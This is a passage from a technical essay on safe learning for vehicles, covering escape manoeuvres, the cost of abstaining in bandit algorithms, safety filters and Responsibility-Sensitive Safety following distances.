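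*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) measured how often a vehicle that looks safe has already run out of escapes. The experiment sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle, varying heading, speed, sideways slip and rate of turn, and used a learned model of the vehicle to simulate 22 escape manoeuvres from each state over 1.5 seconds. Eighteen manoeuvres combined three braking levels with six ways of steering, and the other four were swerves at full throttle. Checking only the geometry marked 8.57% of the states as unsafe, while checking for an escape marked 10.95%. So in 2.60% of the states that looked safe by geometry, none of the 22 manoeuvres would have avoided a crash.

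With only one escape manoeuvre, that figure was 6.53%. In more than half of the states that seemed hopeless, the vehicle could have escaped with a different manoeuvre. Relying on a single fixed reflex, even a sensible one, therefore makes the vehicle less safe than it could be. The percentages depend on which states the experiment sampled, so they do not measure the share of time that cars on real roads spend in such states.

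What counts as a lasting escape also depends on the type of vehicle. For a multirotor, *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) calls a state viable only if some sequence of controls keeps the aircraft within its limits and brings it to an equilibrium. Hovering is one such equilibrium if we ignore the battery. A fixed-wing aircraft has no equilibrium at zero speed, and *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses "safe periodic sets" instead. A simple example is a circle that stays clear of the terrain. An aircraft that can reach the circle can keep flying it until fuel runs low.

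### Why nobody can promise safety forever

Permanent safety is hard to guarantee in traffic because other people control most of the obstacles. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concludes that it is not achievable in general, although the paper's method does achieve it in two special cases. Two cars approaching each other on an ordinary two-lane road at a combined 60 m/s are less than a second from meeting when they are 50 m apart. If either driver might swerve at any moment, much of normal driving could not be guaranteed safe. Any practical calculation therefore assumes something about how other road users behave, and its conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption.

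Crowds cause a similar problem at walking pace. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that the set of possible inevitable collision states often becomes so large that a robot has to stop and wait too much. They replaced the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability of collision, which lets the robot move through the crowd if its designers accept some risk. Other roboticists use "passive" safety, which guarantees only that the robot will be standing still if a collision is unavoidable. That is reasonable for a slow indoor robot, but much less so for a car in a motorway lane.

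The boundary is also hard to compute. LaValle wrote in his textbook that there was no practical way to determine accurately whether a collision was already unavoidable from a given state. Methods have since improved. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained neural networks on solutions computed in advance, because solving the problem again for each new environment takes too long. The networks helped ground robots and drones avoid collisions better than purely geometric methods, and one method handled systems described by up to 13 variables. But the networks only approximate the boundary, and they depend on a model of the vehicle that can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. On snow that limits braking to 2 m/s², the car at 30 m/s needs 225 m to stop after the brakes act, instead of 75 m.

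### From chat assistants to motorway traffic

The table orders five systems roughly from most to least inert. The figures for vehicles come from the examples above.

| System | Send no command | Repeat the last command | Come to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | No reply appears | It repeats its last reply | It is always at rest |
| Robot arm bolted to the floor | Brakes lock the joints | It moves until something blocks it | It stops quickly and stays there |
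| Hovering drone at 100 m | It hits the ground in 4.5 s | It can drift 43 m in 10 s | It hovers until the battery runs low |
| Fixed-wing drone at 100 m | It glides for about 1 km | It keeps its line or circle until wind or terrain interferes | Impossible in the air |
| Car on a motorway | It loses a 1 m margin in about 1 s on a curve | It does the same where a curve begins or ends | It needs 90 m, then stands in traffic |

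A car ranks below a fixed-wing drone, even though the car can stop and the drone cannot. The drone usually has a lot of empty air around it, while the car has about a metre on either side and other vehicles in front and behind. In a narrow valley the order could easily reverse. The ranking also depends on whether doing nothing means turning the motors off or leaving them on. A fixed-wing drone stays up far longer than a multirotor with the motors off, but the multirotor is better at waiting with them on.

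Whether a machine can stay inert depends on its situation as much as on the machine itself. A parked car belongs near the top of the table, and a robot arm holding a ladle of molten metal over a walkway belongs further down. A designer therefore can't certify that a vehicle will always have a safe abstain action.

### Should inaction be the default?

Researchers who study side effects commonly subtract a penalty from an agent's reward for every change it causes compared with a baseline, which is often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a baseline should represent safe behaviour. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but on a highway it would probably cause a crash. Some versions of the method reset the baseline at every step to what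 would happen if the agent did nothing from the previous moment on. This is a particular problem for a car, which is nearly always moving at that moment. A baseline that starts at the beginning of the task also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed.

An unsafe baseline can also make bad behaviour look acceptable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a car on a winding road, where inaction at any point leads to a crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car gets no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

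A broader dispute is whether a "no operation" command, or no-op, deserves special status at all. One view, which comes naturally to people who build real-time controllers, is that it doesn't, because every option carries some expected harm, including leaving things as they are. On this view, the controller should choose the option with the least expected harm. *better difference making views*, a text on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the ethical version of this argument: if only consequences matter, inaction is not fundamentally special, though it may be in practice.

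The opposing view is that programmers should make no-op the default for AI with broad, general abilities whenever every other option looks bad, since an AI that does nothing will not itself cause a global catastrophe. Supporters of this view argue that telling such a system to minimize expected harm could be very dangerous, because it might lock everyone in padded bunkers to prevent injuries. They accept that the no-op default could kill passengers if the AI were driving a train, so they would keep general AI away from such controls and leave trains and cars to narrower systems. For electricity grids, where stopping a spreading blackout can require split-second decisions, they would keep humans in charge for now. Critics reply that some of the most valuable uses of general AI, such as keeping people alive, constantly involve choices in which every option does some harm.

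So the two sides disagree about general AI, but neither would rely on inaction in a moving vehicle. Minimizing expected harm doesn't fully solve the problem for vehicles either, because the controller has to estimate the harm of each option, and those estimates are least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where a cautious learner would abstain. A default that engineers have chosen in advance is still useful in those situations, but it has to be a manoeuvre rather than inaction.

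*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, but says such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. At 30 m/s, this requires a human who is ready to decide. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They call designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

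## What is left of the guarantee when abstaining has a price

Liaw and Plaut's guarantee assumes that abstaining carries no penalty, but a car that brakes to a halt on a motorway is delayed and risks being hit by another car. To find out how much of the guarantee still holds for such a car, we replace the abstain reward of 0 with −c(x), where c(x) ≥ 0 is the penalty for abstaining on input x. Liaw and Plaut do not study this version of the problem, so the derivations below extend their proof.

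Some machines lose almost nothing by abstaining. Plaut describes an experiment in which 12 language models worked as agents on 144 simulated tasks. Instructions on when to quit a task raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03, although part of the effect may have come from the reminder about safety and not from quitting. A program can quit a task without leaving a vehicle in motion. Vehicles lose more by abstaining, and the effect on the guarantee depends on the nature of that loss.

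### The price is known and always the same

Suppose every abstention gives a reward of −c instead of 0, where c is a known positive constant. Regret is a difference between rewards, so adding c to the rewards for both abstaining and committing leaves it unchanged. Abstaining is then worth 0 again, and committing is worth r(x) + c. The new commit reward is still L-Lipschitz and positive at the origin, so the original proof still holds, except that the upper limit on the commit reward is 1 + c instead of 1.

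That limit matters mainly outside the trusted region, where the agent always abstains. Each of these forced abstentions can now miss 1 + c. (The limit also enters if the bin averages mislead the agent, but this has a probability of at most 1/T and adds no more than about 1 + c to the expected total.) The first part of the regret bound stays as it was, and the tail term, which covers the forced abstentions, becomes

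(1 + c) · T · Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

Regret is still sublinear for any fixed c. In the earlier run of 500,000 rounds with Cauchy inputs, the roughly 24,200 forced abstentions could add at most 24,200 to regret. With c = 5, they can add up to 145,200.

The agent's behaviour changes too, because it should now close a bin only if committing there is worse than −c. If r(x) = 1 − |x| and c = 5, the distance at which the agent should stop committing rises from 1 unit to 6. At 2 units, for example, a commit loses 1 and an abstention loses 5, so the agent should keep committing. The agent also takes longer to close bins that really are harmful. At 11 units, a commit loses 10, only 5 more than abstaining, and closing the bin typically takes five commits instead of two, which raises the total loss from those commits from about 20 to about 50.

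When the penalty c for abstaining is high, committing is sometimes certain to be the better choice even before the agent has any data. A commit at distance ‖x‖ loses less than L‖x‖, so it beats abstaining wherever L‖x‖ is below c. With L = 1 and c = 20, this holds out to 20 units, but the trusted region for 500,000 rounds ends at 13.1. An agent that followed the published rule would lose 20 by abstaining on an input 15 units out, where committing would lose at most 15. The designer therefore has to give the trusted region a radius of at least c/L. This means that a vehicle has to rely on its task policy in less familiar situations if its fallback carries a larger penalty.

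### Low regret can hide a growing loss

Regret compares the agent with the better of committing and abstaining, so it can be low even when both options are bad. With the same reward function, Cauchy inputs and a price of 5, an agent that knows all the rewards from the start commits within 6 units of the origin and abstains beyond. Its regret is zero, yet it loses about 0.78 per round on average, or 390,000 over the run. With a price of zero, such an agent would gain about 140,000. A learner with sublinear regret approaches the informed agent's performance, so at a price of 5 it also ends up losing about 0.78 per round for as long as it runs.

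The same thing can happen with catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that one motorway stop in 100,000 ends in a fatal rear-end collision. The 24,200 forced stops then cause 0.24 fatal crashes on average. Over a billion rounds, the share of rounds with a forced stop falls from 4.8% to 3.1%, so the average regret from these stops falls too. But there are now 31 million of them, with about 310 fatal crashes. Forced abstentions could only waste reward when abstaining was free, but here they can kill people, and the number of forced abstentions grows with the length of the run.

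Research on abstaining at a fixed price is much older than the work on catastrophes. Yang traces it to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on classification. In Yang's own bandit model, the agent knows the price. It also sees the outcome even when it abstains, which a vehicle cannot do. One motivating example is a medical trial in which the researchers buy insurance against bad results but still observe what the treatment does.

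Yang's algorithm relies heavily on this. In the version where each abstention adds a fixed c to the regret, an agent with K options abstains in every round t for which √(K/t) ≥ c. With two options and c = 0.1, it abstains for the first 200 rounds and learns from all of them. A car that brakes instead of overtaking would add 0.1 to its regret in each of those rounds and learn nothing about overtaking.

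### The price rises with unfamiliarity

A constant penalty for abstaining is often unrealistic, because the conditions that make a task policy unreliable can also make the fallback more dangerous. In thick fog, a driving policy trained in clear weather may fail, but a car that stops in its lane is also harder for the drivers behind it to see. In strong wind, a drone may not be able to follow its route, but landing is also harder.

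So let c(x) grow with distance from the origin, and assume that the agent knows it and that it changes by at most M per unit of distance. Adding c(x) to both rewards again makes abstaining worth 0. The commit reward becomes r(x) + c(x), which can change by at most L + M per unit of distance, so L + M replaces L in the bound. Inside the trusted region, the price can only grow in proportion to ln T, which does no lasting damage. Outside it, the agent can miss 1 + c(x) on each input, and the tail term becomes

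T · E[ (1 + c(x)) · 1{‖x‖ > ln T} ]

The indicator 1{‖x‖ > ln T} is 1 for inputs outside the ball and 0 otherwise, so only inputs outside the ball contribute to the expectation. If the average price over all inputs is finite, the expectation shrinks to zero as the ball grows, and regret is still sublinear. If the average price is infinite, the tail term is infinite for every T, and the bound gives no guarantee.

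Whether the average is finite depends on the inputs as much as on the price:

| Inputs | Price beyond the ball | Tail term after 500,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 5 | \|x\| | about 0.03 |
| Cauchy | 5 | about 145,000 |
| Cauchy | √\|x\| | about 200,000 |
| Cauchy | \|x\| | infinite |

With Gaussian inputs, even a penalty for abstaining that grows in proportion to distance hardly matters, because almost no inputs lie outside the ball. With Cauchy inputs, the theorem still holds when the penalty grows as the square root of distance, but it is weak. The tail term allows an average regret of 0.40 per round after 500,000 rounds and 0.31 after a billion.

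### When caution no longer helps

An infinite bound could simply mean that the proof is too crude and that a better algorithm would succeed. With a price proportional to distance, however, no algorithm can succeed. Suppose the agent has one-dimensional inputs whose average distance from the origin is infinite, and knows that abstaining earns −a|x|. There are two possible worlds:

- In the good world, committing always earns 1.
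- In the bad world, committing earns 1 − 2a|x|.

Both satisfy the assumptions on the commit reward as long as L is at least 2a. The agent has no data in the first round, so it must behave the same way in both worlds. Let p(x) be the probability that it commits on a first input x. This covers any rule, including a cautious one that commits only near the origin.

1. In the good world, abstaining earns −a|x| where committing would have earned 1. The agent's expected regret for the round is E[(1 − p(x))(1 + a|x|)].
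2. In the bad world, committing earns 1 − 2a|x| where abstaining would have earned −a|x|. The expected regret is at least E[p(x)(a|x| − 1)].
3. The two amounts add up to at least E[a|x| + 1 − 2p(x)], which is at least a · E|x| − 1.
4. E|x| is infinite, so the sum is infinite, and the agent's expected regret is infinite in at least one of the two worlds.

As before, later rounds cannot reduce this regret. Caution avoids infinite regret in Liaw and Plaut's theorem, but not here. An agent that always abstains on distant inputs has infinite expected regret in the good world, and an agent that always commits on them has it in the bad world.

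The cost of each mistake on a single input explains the difference. Put the input 100 units from the origin and let a = 1 and L = 2:

| | Cost of wrongly abstaining | Cost of wrongly committing |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining is free | 1 | 199 |
| Abstaining costs 100 | 101 | 99 |

When abstaining carries no penalty, an unsure agent should abstain, because it risks missing a gain of 1 to avoid a loss of 199. With a penalty of 100 for abstaining, wrongly abstaining and wrongly acting are about equally bad, so the agent gains nothing by favouring either.

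The infinities come from a model in which inputs have no maximum distance. Real conditions have limits. Fog, for example, can hide at most the whole road. If we discard Cauchy inputs more than a million units out, the average distance drops to about 8.8, and with a = 1 we can conclude only that the agent loses at least 3.9 in the first round in one of the two worlds. So the result does not prove that a cautious car must do badly. But the difference in harm that made caution the right policy disappears at any distance where the fallback is about as dangerous as the task policy might be.

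### The price is unknown

So far the agent has known how much harm abstaining can do. A car that has never stopped in a particular tunnel may not know how dangerous it is to stop there. If it can find out only by stopping, abstaining becomes another action to explore.

This brings back the Heaven or Hell problem. Suppose that on some distant input, one of the two actions earns 0 and the other earns −D, and the agent doesn't know which is which. As before, its expected loss is at least D/2 in one of the two cases, however it chooses. With D = T, that first choice alone can make regret linear. The rule "abstain if the input is outside the trusted region" is no longer justified, because the agent has no more reason to trust its fallback there than its task policy.

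Research on "conservative" bandits seems to suggest the opposite. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to test new versions of its website without letting revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time. The default action is to use the existing website. The algorithm keeps a budget, the amount by which its earnings so far exceed 90% of what the default would have earned. It experiments only if the budget can cover the worst case, and otherwise uses the default to build the budget up again.

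If the default earns 0.5 per round, for example, each default round adds 0.05 to the budget, and an experiment that earns nothing uses 0.45. Nine default rounds therefore offset one failed experiment. Wu and colleagues first assume that the algorithm knows what the default earns, then find that having to learn it is "not a great hindrance". *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) similarly finds that when rewards depend linearly on the context, regret grows at the same rate whether or not the learner knows the default's reward in advance.

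Neither result applies to a vehicle with a dangerous fallback. Wu and colleagues assume average rewards between 0 and 1, so trying the default a few times to measure its reward can't do much harm. That isn't true when losses are unlimited, because no budget can then cover the worst case.

Their accounting also works only if the default earns a positive reward. If the default loses c per round, then "90% of what the default would have earned" is −0.9c, so each use of the default falls 0.1c short and shrinks the budget. A designer could instead let the learner lose up to 10% more than the default would, but this allows more damage the worse the default is.

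A vehicle's designers can avoid some of this by measuring how much harm abstaining causes before they deploy it. Wu and colleagues make the same point about default actions that a company has long used. But the measurements help most in conditions similar to those where they were taken, and a cautious agent needs its fallback mainly in new conditions.

### Stopping changes what happens next

In the bandit model, the next input does not depend on what the agent has just done. This assumption is reasonable for a drone that decides each morning whether to take off, but not for a moving car. If a car brakes to a halt on a motorway, its next inputs are those of a stationary car.

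Two steps of the proof then fail. The tail term counts forced abstentions by multiplying T by a fixed probability of an unfamiliar input, but that probability now depends on the agent's actions. The samples averaged in each bin are also no longer independent, because each action affects which inputs arrive later.

One abstention can make further abstentions much more likely. Suppose that 4.8% of inputs are unfamiliar while the car is driving, but that 99% of the inputs that follow an abstention are unfamiliar, because the task policy has hardly ever started from a standstill in a motorway lane. In the long run, the car then abstains in about 83% of rounds instead of 4.8%. The algorithm always abstains on unfamiliar inputs, so a car that stops for a brief patch of fog may stay where it is after the fog has cleared.

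Committing also has delayed effects. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the budget idea to environments in which actions change the next state. They point out that an action can be safe for one step and still lead to a state from which good performance is no longer possible. Every use of the default adds to the budget in a bandit, but it may not in their setting, because the learner may have reached a state that the default policy would never have entered and where it may do badly.

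The algorithm still stays close to the default's performance with high probability, but the proof assumes an ergodic environment, in which the agent eventually gets from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. The proof therefore doesn't cover environments where the agent can be permanently wrecked.

### Regret on one sequence of states or two

If actions affect later inputs, there are two ways to define regret, and they can give very different answers. Suppose a car earns 1 per round for driving normally and −5 per round for standing in a motorway lane. Pulling away from a standstill into fast traffic is just as bad, so it also earns −5. The car brakes for no good reason in round 1 and then stands in the lane until round 100.

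Under the bandit definition, regret in each round is what the best action would have earned on the input the car actually faced, minus what the car earned. In round 1, driving on would have earned 1 and the car got −5, so its regret is 6. In each of the other 99 rounds, both actions earn −5, so the regret is 0. The total is 6, and the average per round falls the longer the car stands there.

The alternative is to let a reference policy make its own trip from the same starting point. That policy drives on and earns 100 over the 100 rounds, while the car earns −500, so the regret is 600.

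Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, objected to the one-sequence definition because it compares the learner with someone who secretly plays a different action while the environment keeps reacting to the learner's own past, which cannot happen. They note that an algorithm could even achieve low regret by provoking the environment into punishing every action equally, in which case it would be "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

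Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner with what a fixed action would have earned if the learner had played it from the beginning. They proved that no bandit algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear in every environment. In their proof, the environment penalizes one possible first action. If the learner takes it, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases. If the learner takes the penalized action with probability ½, its expected policy regret over T rounds is about T/2, all of it due to the first move.

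Arora and colleagues also found that the problem is solvable if the learner's actions stop affecting the environment after a fixed number of rounds. The learner can then repeat each action for a batch of rounds longer than that number and judge the action by its average over the batch. This turns an ordinary regret of order √T into a policy regret of order T^(2/3). A car that stops on the hard shoulder and later rejoins the traffic may meet this condition, but a fatal crash does not, because its effects are permanent.

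In their work on mentors, Plaut and colleagues use two sequences. The mentor and the learner start from the same state, each then moves through its own states, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1, as it should. They split this regret into two parts by asking what the mentor would earn in the states that the learner visits:

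- Action-based regret is what the learner loses by acting worse than the mentor would in the learner's own states.
- State-based regret is what it loses by being in worse states than the mentor.

If the mentor is a driver who would have kept going, the car's regret of 600 consists of 6 for the action and 594 for the states. The bandit definition counts only the 6. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can keep both parts sublinear even in environments with traps, but the learner needs a mentor. Liaw and Plaut's theorem doesn't require one, but it only limits regret on the learner's own inputs.

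### Can abstaining mean any safe policy?

Plaut reads abstaining broadly, as following any fallback policy already known to be safe, which answers the simplest objection, that a vehicle cannot do nothing. A car could pull over, for example, or a drone could fly home. If the fallback's price is always the same, the constant-price result above applies. But a vehicle's fallback must meet several conditions before it can replace the abstain action.

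The fallback routine has to be safe when started from any state in which the learner might switch to it, including states the vehicle would reach only under the task policy. Garcelon and colleagues describe this problem for default policies. A routine that pulls over reliably from the slow lane may fail when the car is in the fast lane next to a lorry. Engineers can establish this kind of safety for some vehicles, given a model of the vehicle and the traffic around it.

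The vehicle must also be able to finish the manoeuvre. The bandit agent makes a new choice in every round. If a round is one control step of a hundredth of a second, the agent can start to pull over and then abandon the manoeuvre halfway across a lane, and a policy that is safe when followed to the end may be unsafe when interrupted. If a round is a whole trip, the agent can abstain only before it sets off. A round would have to last as long as the manoeuvre, and the next input would still depend on where the manoeuvre ended.

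Evidence that the fallback is safe has to cover unfamiliar conditions, because that is when the agent will use it. A pull-over routine that relies on the same cameras as the task policy may fail in the same fog. A simpler routine that needs less information could be more robust, but someone has to check that it is.

Plaut and colleagues note that theoretical work that assumes a fully safe policy usually also resets the agent periodically, so a fallback that ends somewhere useless does no lasting harm. A car that has stopped on a motorway does not get reset to the start of its trip. The broader definition of abstaining therefore keeps the theorem intact by leaving the hardest part of the problem to the people who design and certify the fallback.

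Plaut's agenda does not cover machines that have no safe fallback, and none of its five proposed projects addresses them directly. Plaut accepts that taking a risk is sometimes necessary, and recommends that the AI system then leave the decision to a supervisor. Because human supervisors can be slow to respond, Plaut wants the system to do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives, but a vehicle without a safe fallback cannot wait safely.

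## Keeping an escape available while learning

A vehicle that cannot wait safely can still always keep an escape available. Engineers choose a fallback policy, such as braking in lane, and work out the states from which it is sure to succeed. The learner may then experiment as long as the vehicle stays within those states. The controller checks the next state before the vehicle reaches it, whereas Liaw and Plaut's agent checks whether its current input is familiar, which can be too late in a moving vehicle.

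### The safe-set rule

Write s for the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, including positions and speeds, and a for the action. The next state also depends on things outside the vehicle's control, such as gusts, slippery patches and other drivers. Call these the disturbance w, and let W be the set of disturbances that the designers consider possible. Then

next state = f(s, a, w), with w in W

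The safe set S of a fallback policy φ contains every state from which φ, if left to run, avoids catastrophe forever, whatever disturbances from W occur. At each step the learner proposes an action a, and the controller applies one rule:

- If f(s, a, w) is in S for every w in W, take the learner's action.
- Otherwise, take the fallback's action, φ(s).

Control engineers call a controller of this kind a safety filter or a shield.

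The car in the earlier example is 80 m from a wall and moving at 30 m/s. Its fallback is to brake at 6 m/s², so its safe set is all states in which the wall is at least v²/12 away, or 75 m at this speed. In this example, the controller decides ten times a second and the learner always proposes holding the current speed. After one step at that speed the car would be 77 m from the wall, which is still enough, so the controller allows it. Another step would leave it at 74 m, so the controller brakes instead.

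The car now has 2 m to spare. The controller keeps braking until the speed drops just below 20 m/s, at which point the car covers less than 2 m in a tenth of a second at constant speed. The controller then lets the learner act once more, after which the car brakes to a halt about 2 cm from the wall. The ride is unpleasant, but the car does not crash, even though the learner never proposes braking.

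### Why the rule works

The proof is by induction.

1. The vehicle starts in S.
2. Suppose it is in S at some step and the controller takes the learner's action. The next state is in S, because the controller has just checked every possible next state.
3. Suppose the controller takes the fallback's action instead. The next state is again in S. If it were not, some sequence of disturbances could lead the fallback from there to a catastrophe. The same sequence, with the present step added at the front, would lead it there from the current state, so the current state could not have been in S.
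4. The vehicle is therefore in S at every step, and no state in S is a catastrophe.

The proof does not depend on how good the learner is, so an untrained policy that acts at random is as safe as an expert one. It does not depend on the length of the run either. The abstention bandit takes bigger risks when it has a longer run ahead, but here a fatal crash is never an acceptable risk, however many trips the vehicle will make.

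The rule also covers interrupted manoeuvres. The learner can take over while the car is pulling over only if the fallback could start again from wherever the learner's actions leave the car. If the fallback depends on how much of the manoeuvre is complete, the state has to include that information.

S is usually smaller than the set of viable states, since it includes only the states from which φ would find an escape. Designers can safely underestimate S, because the controller then hands over to the fallback earlier than necessary. If they overestimate it, step 2 of the proof fails.

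### What the designers have to know

The rule needs four kinds of information before the learner takes its first action.

- **The vehicle's dynamics.** If the car in the example can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 90 m to stop. It was then already outside its safe set at 80 m.
- **The possible disturbances.** W has to include the strongest gust and the slipperiest patch of road that the vehicle will meet.
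- **The behaviour of others.** If W allows any driver to swerve at any moment, S is nearly empty in ordinary traffic. Designers therefore have to rule some behaviour out.
- **The current state.** If the sensors can misjudge the distance to the wall by 3 m, the controller has to assume that the wall is 3 m closer than it looks.

Liaw and Plaut's agent, which can abstain for free, needs no model of how the world moves.

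### Following another car at 30 m/s

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies this approach to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They wanted a proof of safety because test driving cannot supply enough evidence. They estimate that human drivers have a fatal accident about once per million hours. Showing that a car has one only every billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of test driving, repeated after every change to the planning software.

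RSS guarantees that a car will not cause an accident, under stated assumptions about what other drivers may reasonably do. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car with others on all sides cannot prevent them from driving into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is "staying in the parking lot".

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may even be accelerating during that time, at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's speed is u, the smallest safe gap is

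d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough when the front car brakes harder than the rear one, because once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

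Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the 0.5 s delay. The rear car can brake at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

- Before it responds, the rear car covers 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s.
- It then needs 80.1 m to stop.
- The front car stops after 56.25 m.
- The safe gap is 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 m.

At this speed the rear car covers 39 m in 1.3 seconds. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the "proper response". After the delay, it brakes at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it does not set off again while the gap is too small. The proof follows the same pattern as the one above. The gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and when it first does, it is still exactly large enough for the proper response to work.

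When several cars are nearby, the controller calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each of them and obeys the strictest. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. If they required it to accelerate when another car approached quickly from behind, that could conflict with the need to slow down when the car in front braked.

A computer has checked the proof for motion along a lane. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and proves that the model has no collisions. It also translates the verified model into Python, so that researchers can look for cases where a driving simulator behaves differently from the model.

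When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, RSS assumes that both will brake. With the figures above and both cars braking at 6 m/s², they need about 191 m between them. If one driver does not brake, the cars may still crash, and RSS assigns responsibility to that driver.

### When a braking figure is wrong

The 39 m gap is safe only if the figures it is based on are right. The table shows what happens when one of them is wrong and the front car makes an emergency stop.

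| What is different | Gap needed | Result with a 39 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 50 m | Collision at 42 km/h |
| Rear car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6 | 55 m | Collision at 46 km/h |
| Rear car responds after 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 60 m | Collision at about 55 km/h |

A manufacturer can measure its own car's brakes and delay (though both change with wear and weather) but not the brakes of the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and that the rear car cannot know the front car's true maximum braking.

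Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because it reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. In the extreme case, the rear car must treat every car ahead as already stopped, and the safe gap grows to 95 m. If cars are 5 m long, a lane at 30 m/s then carries about 1,080 cars an hour, compared with 2,450 at the 39 m gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the figures, with different values for wet roads, ice and snow. The car's safety then depends partly on a public decision about which risks are reasonable.

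### Learning from a known baseline

Bandit theorists also use a known fallback to limit exploration, but they usually describe it by its reward. In the conservative bandits of Wu and colleagues, the learner's total reward may fall short of what the default action would have given by at most a fraction α. Their algorithm picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, as UCB1 does, but takes the default action instead if a pessimistic estimate of the learner's total reward would fall below that limit.

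The constraint adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of alternatives and μ₀ is the default's average reward. A simpler method, which uses only the default until it has accumulated enough reward to offset the losses from all later exploration, can multiply the regret by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 when α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues also proved that any algorithm meeting the constraint has regret of at least order K/(αμ₀) in some environment.

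These results carry over to vehicles only if harm has a limit and the default has a positive reward. The default must also leave enough known slack. Each use of it adds αμ₀ to the reward the learner can risk on other actions, so if α or μ₀ is tiny, the learner has to use the default nearly all the time. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) likewise assumes that the default has a known, constant and positive reward. It makes the constraint stricter by applying it to the rewards the learner actually receives, rather than to their expected values as earlier work did.

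Even with a limit on harm, a constraint on total reward is wrong for a car. Suppose a crash subtracts 10,000 from the learner's total and each ordinary trip adds 0.05. After about 200,000 trips, the learner has accumulated enough reward to offset a crash, and the constraint allows it to try a manoeuvre that might cause one.

Newer work constrains each action separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action's expected reward to be at least 1 − α times the known reward of the baseline action in that round, so the learner cannot use rewards from earlier rounds to offset a disastrous action. Because rewards are linear in the action, a learner can begin with small departures from the baseline. A car that normally keeps a gap of 60 m might try 58 m. The allowed shortfall in reward determines how far the learner can depart from the baseline.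 If no shortfall were allowed, it could not be sure that any departure met the constraint.

However, the constraint still applies to average reward. If a manoeuvre has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that reduces reward by 10,000, the risk lowers its expected reward by only 0.01, well within a slack of 0.05. The safe-set rule would reject the manoeuvre if the designers had included the crash among the possible outcomes.

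### Bandits that assume no known safe action

A few recent methods are designed to work without a known safe action, but each needs some other guarantee instead. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) studies a learner that chooses how strongly to act, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a doctor chooses a dose. The reward, the cost and the randomness of both grow with the strength of the action. The learner must keep the actual cost below a threshold in each round with probability at least 1 − δ.

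The algorithm does not need to be given a safe starting action, but the model has one built in, since an action of strength zero always has zero cost. The learner gets no information from using it. This is in effect Liaw and Plaut's abstain action, except that the learner can also act at partial strength.

The learner can therefore start gently. If the threshold is 0.5, the expected cost at full strength is at most 1, the noise level is 1 and δ is 0.01, it can begin at about 12% of full strength. This works for a drug or a parked car, but not for a car already doing 30 m/s on a curve, because every control setting then has consequences.

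The guarantee also allows violations. With δ = 0.01, the learner may exceed the threshold about 100 times in 10,000 rounds, and it can also fail if its cost estimate is wrong. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, it exceeded the threshold in only 0.02% of rounds, or about two per run, while a baseline that controlled only the expected cost did so in 13% to 24%. For a fleet, 0.02% would still mean 200 violations in a million rounds, and the guarantee does not limit how serious each one is.

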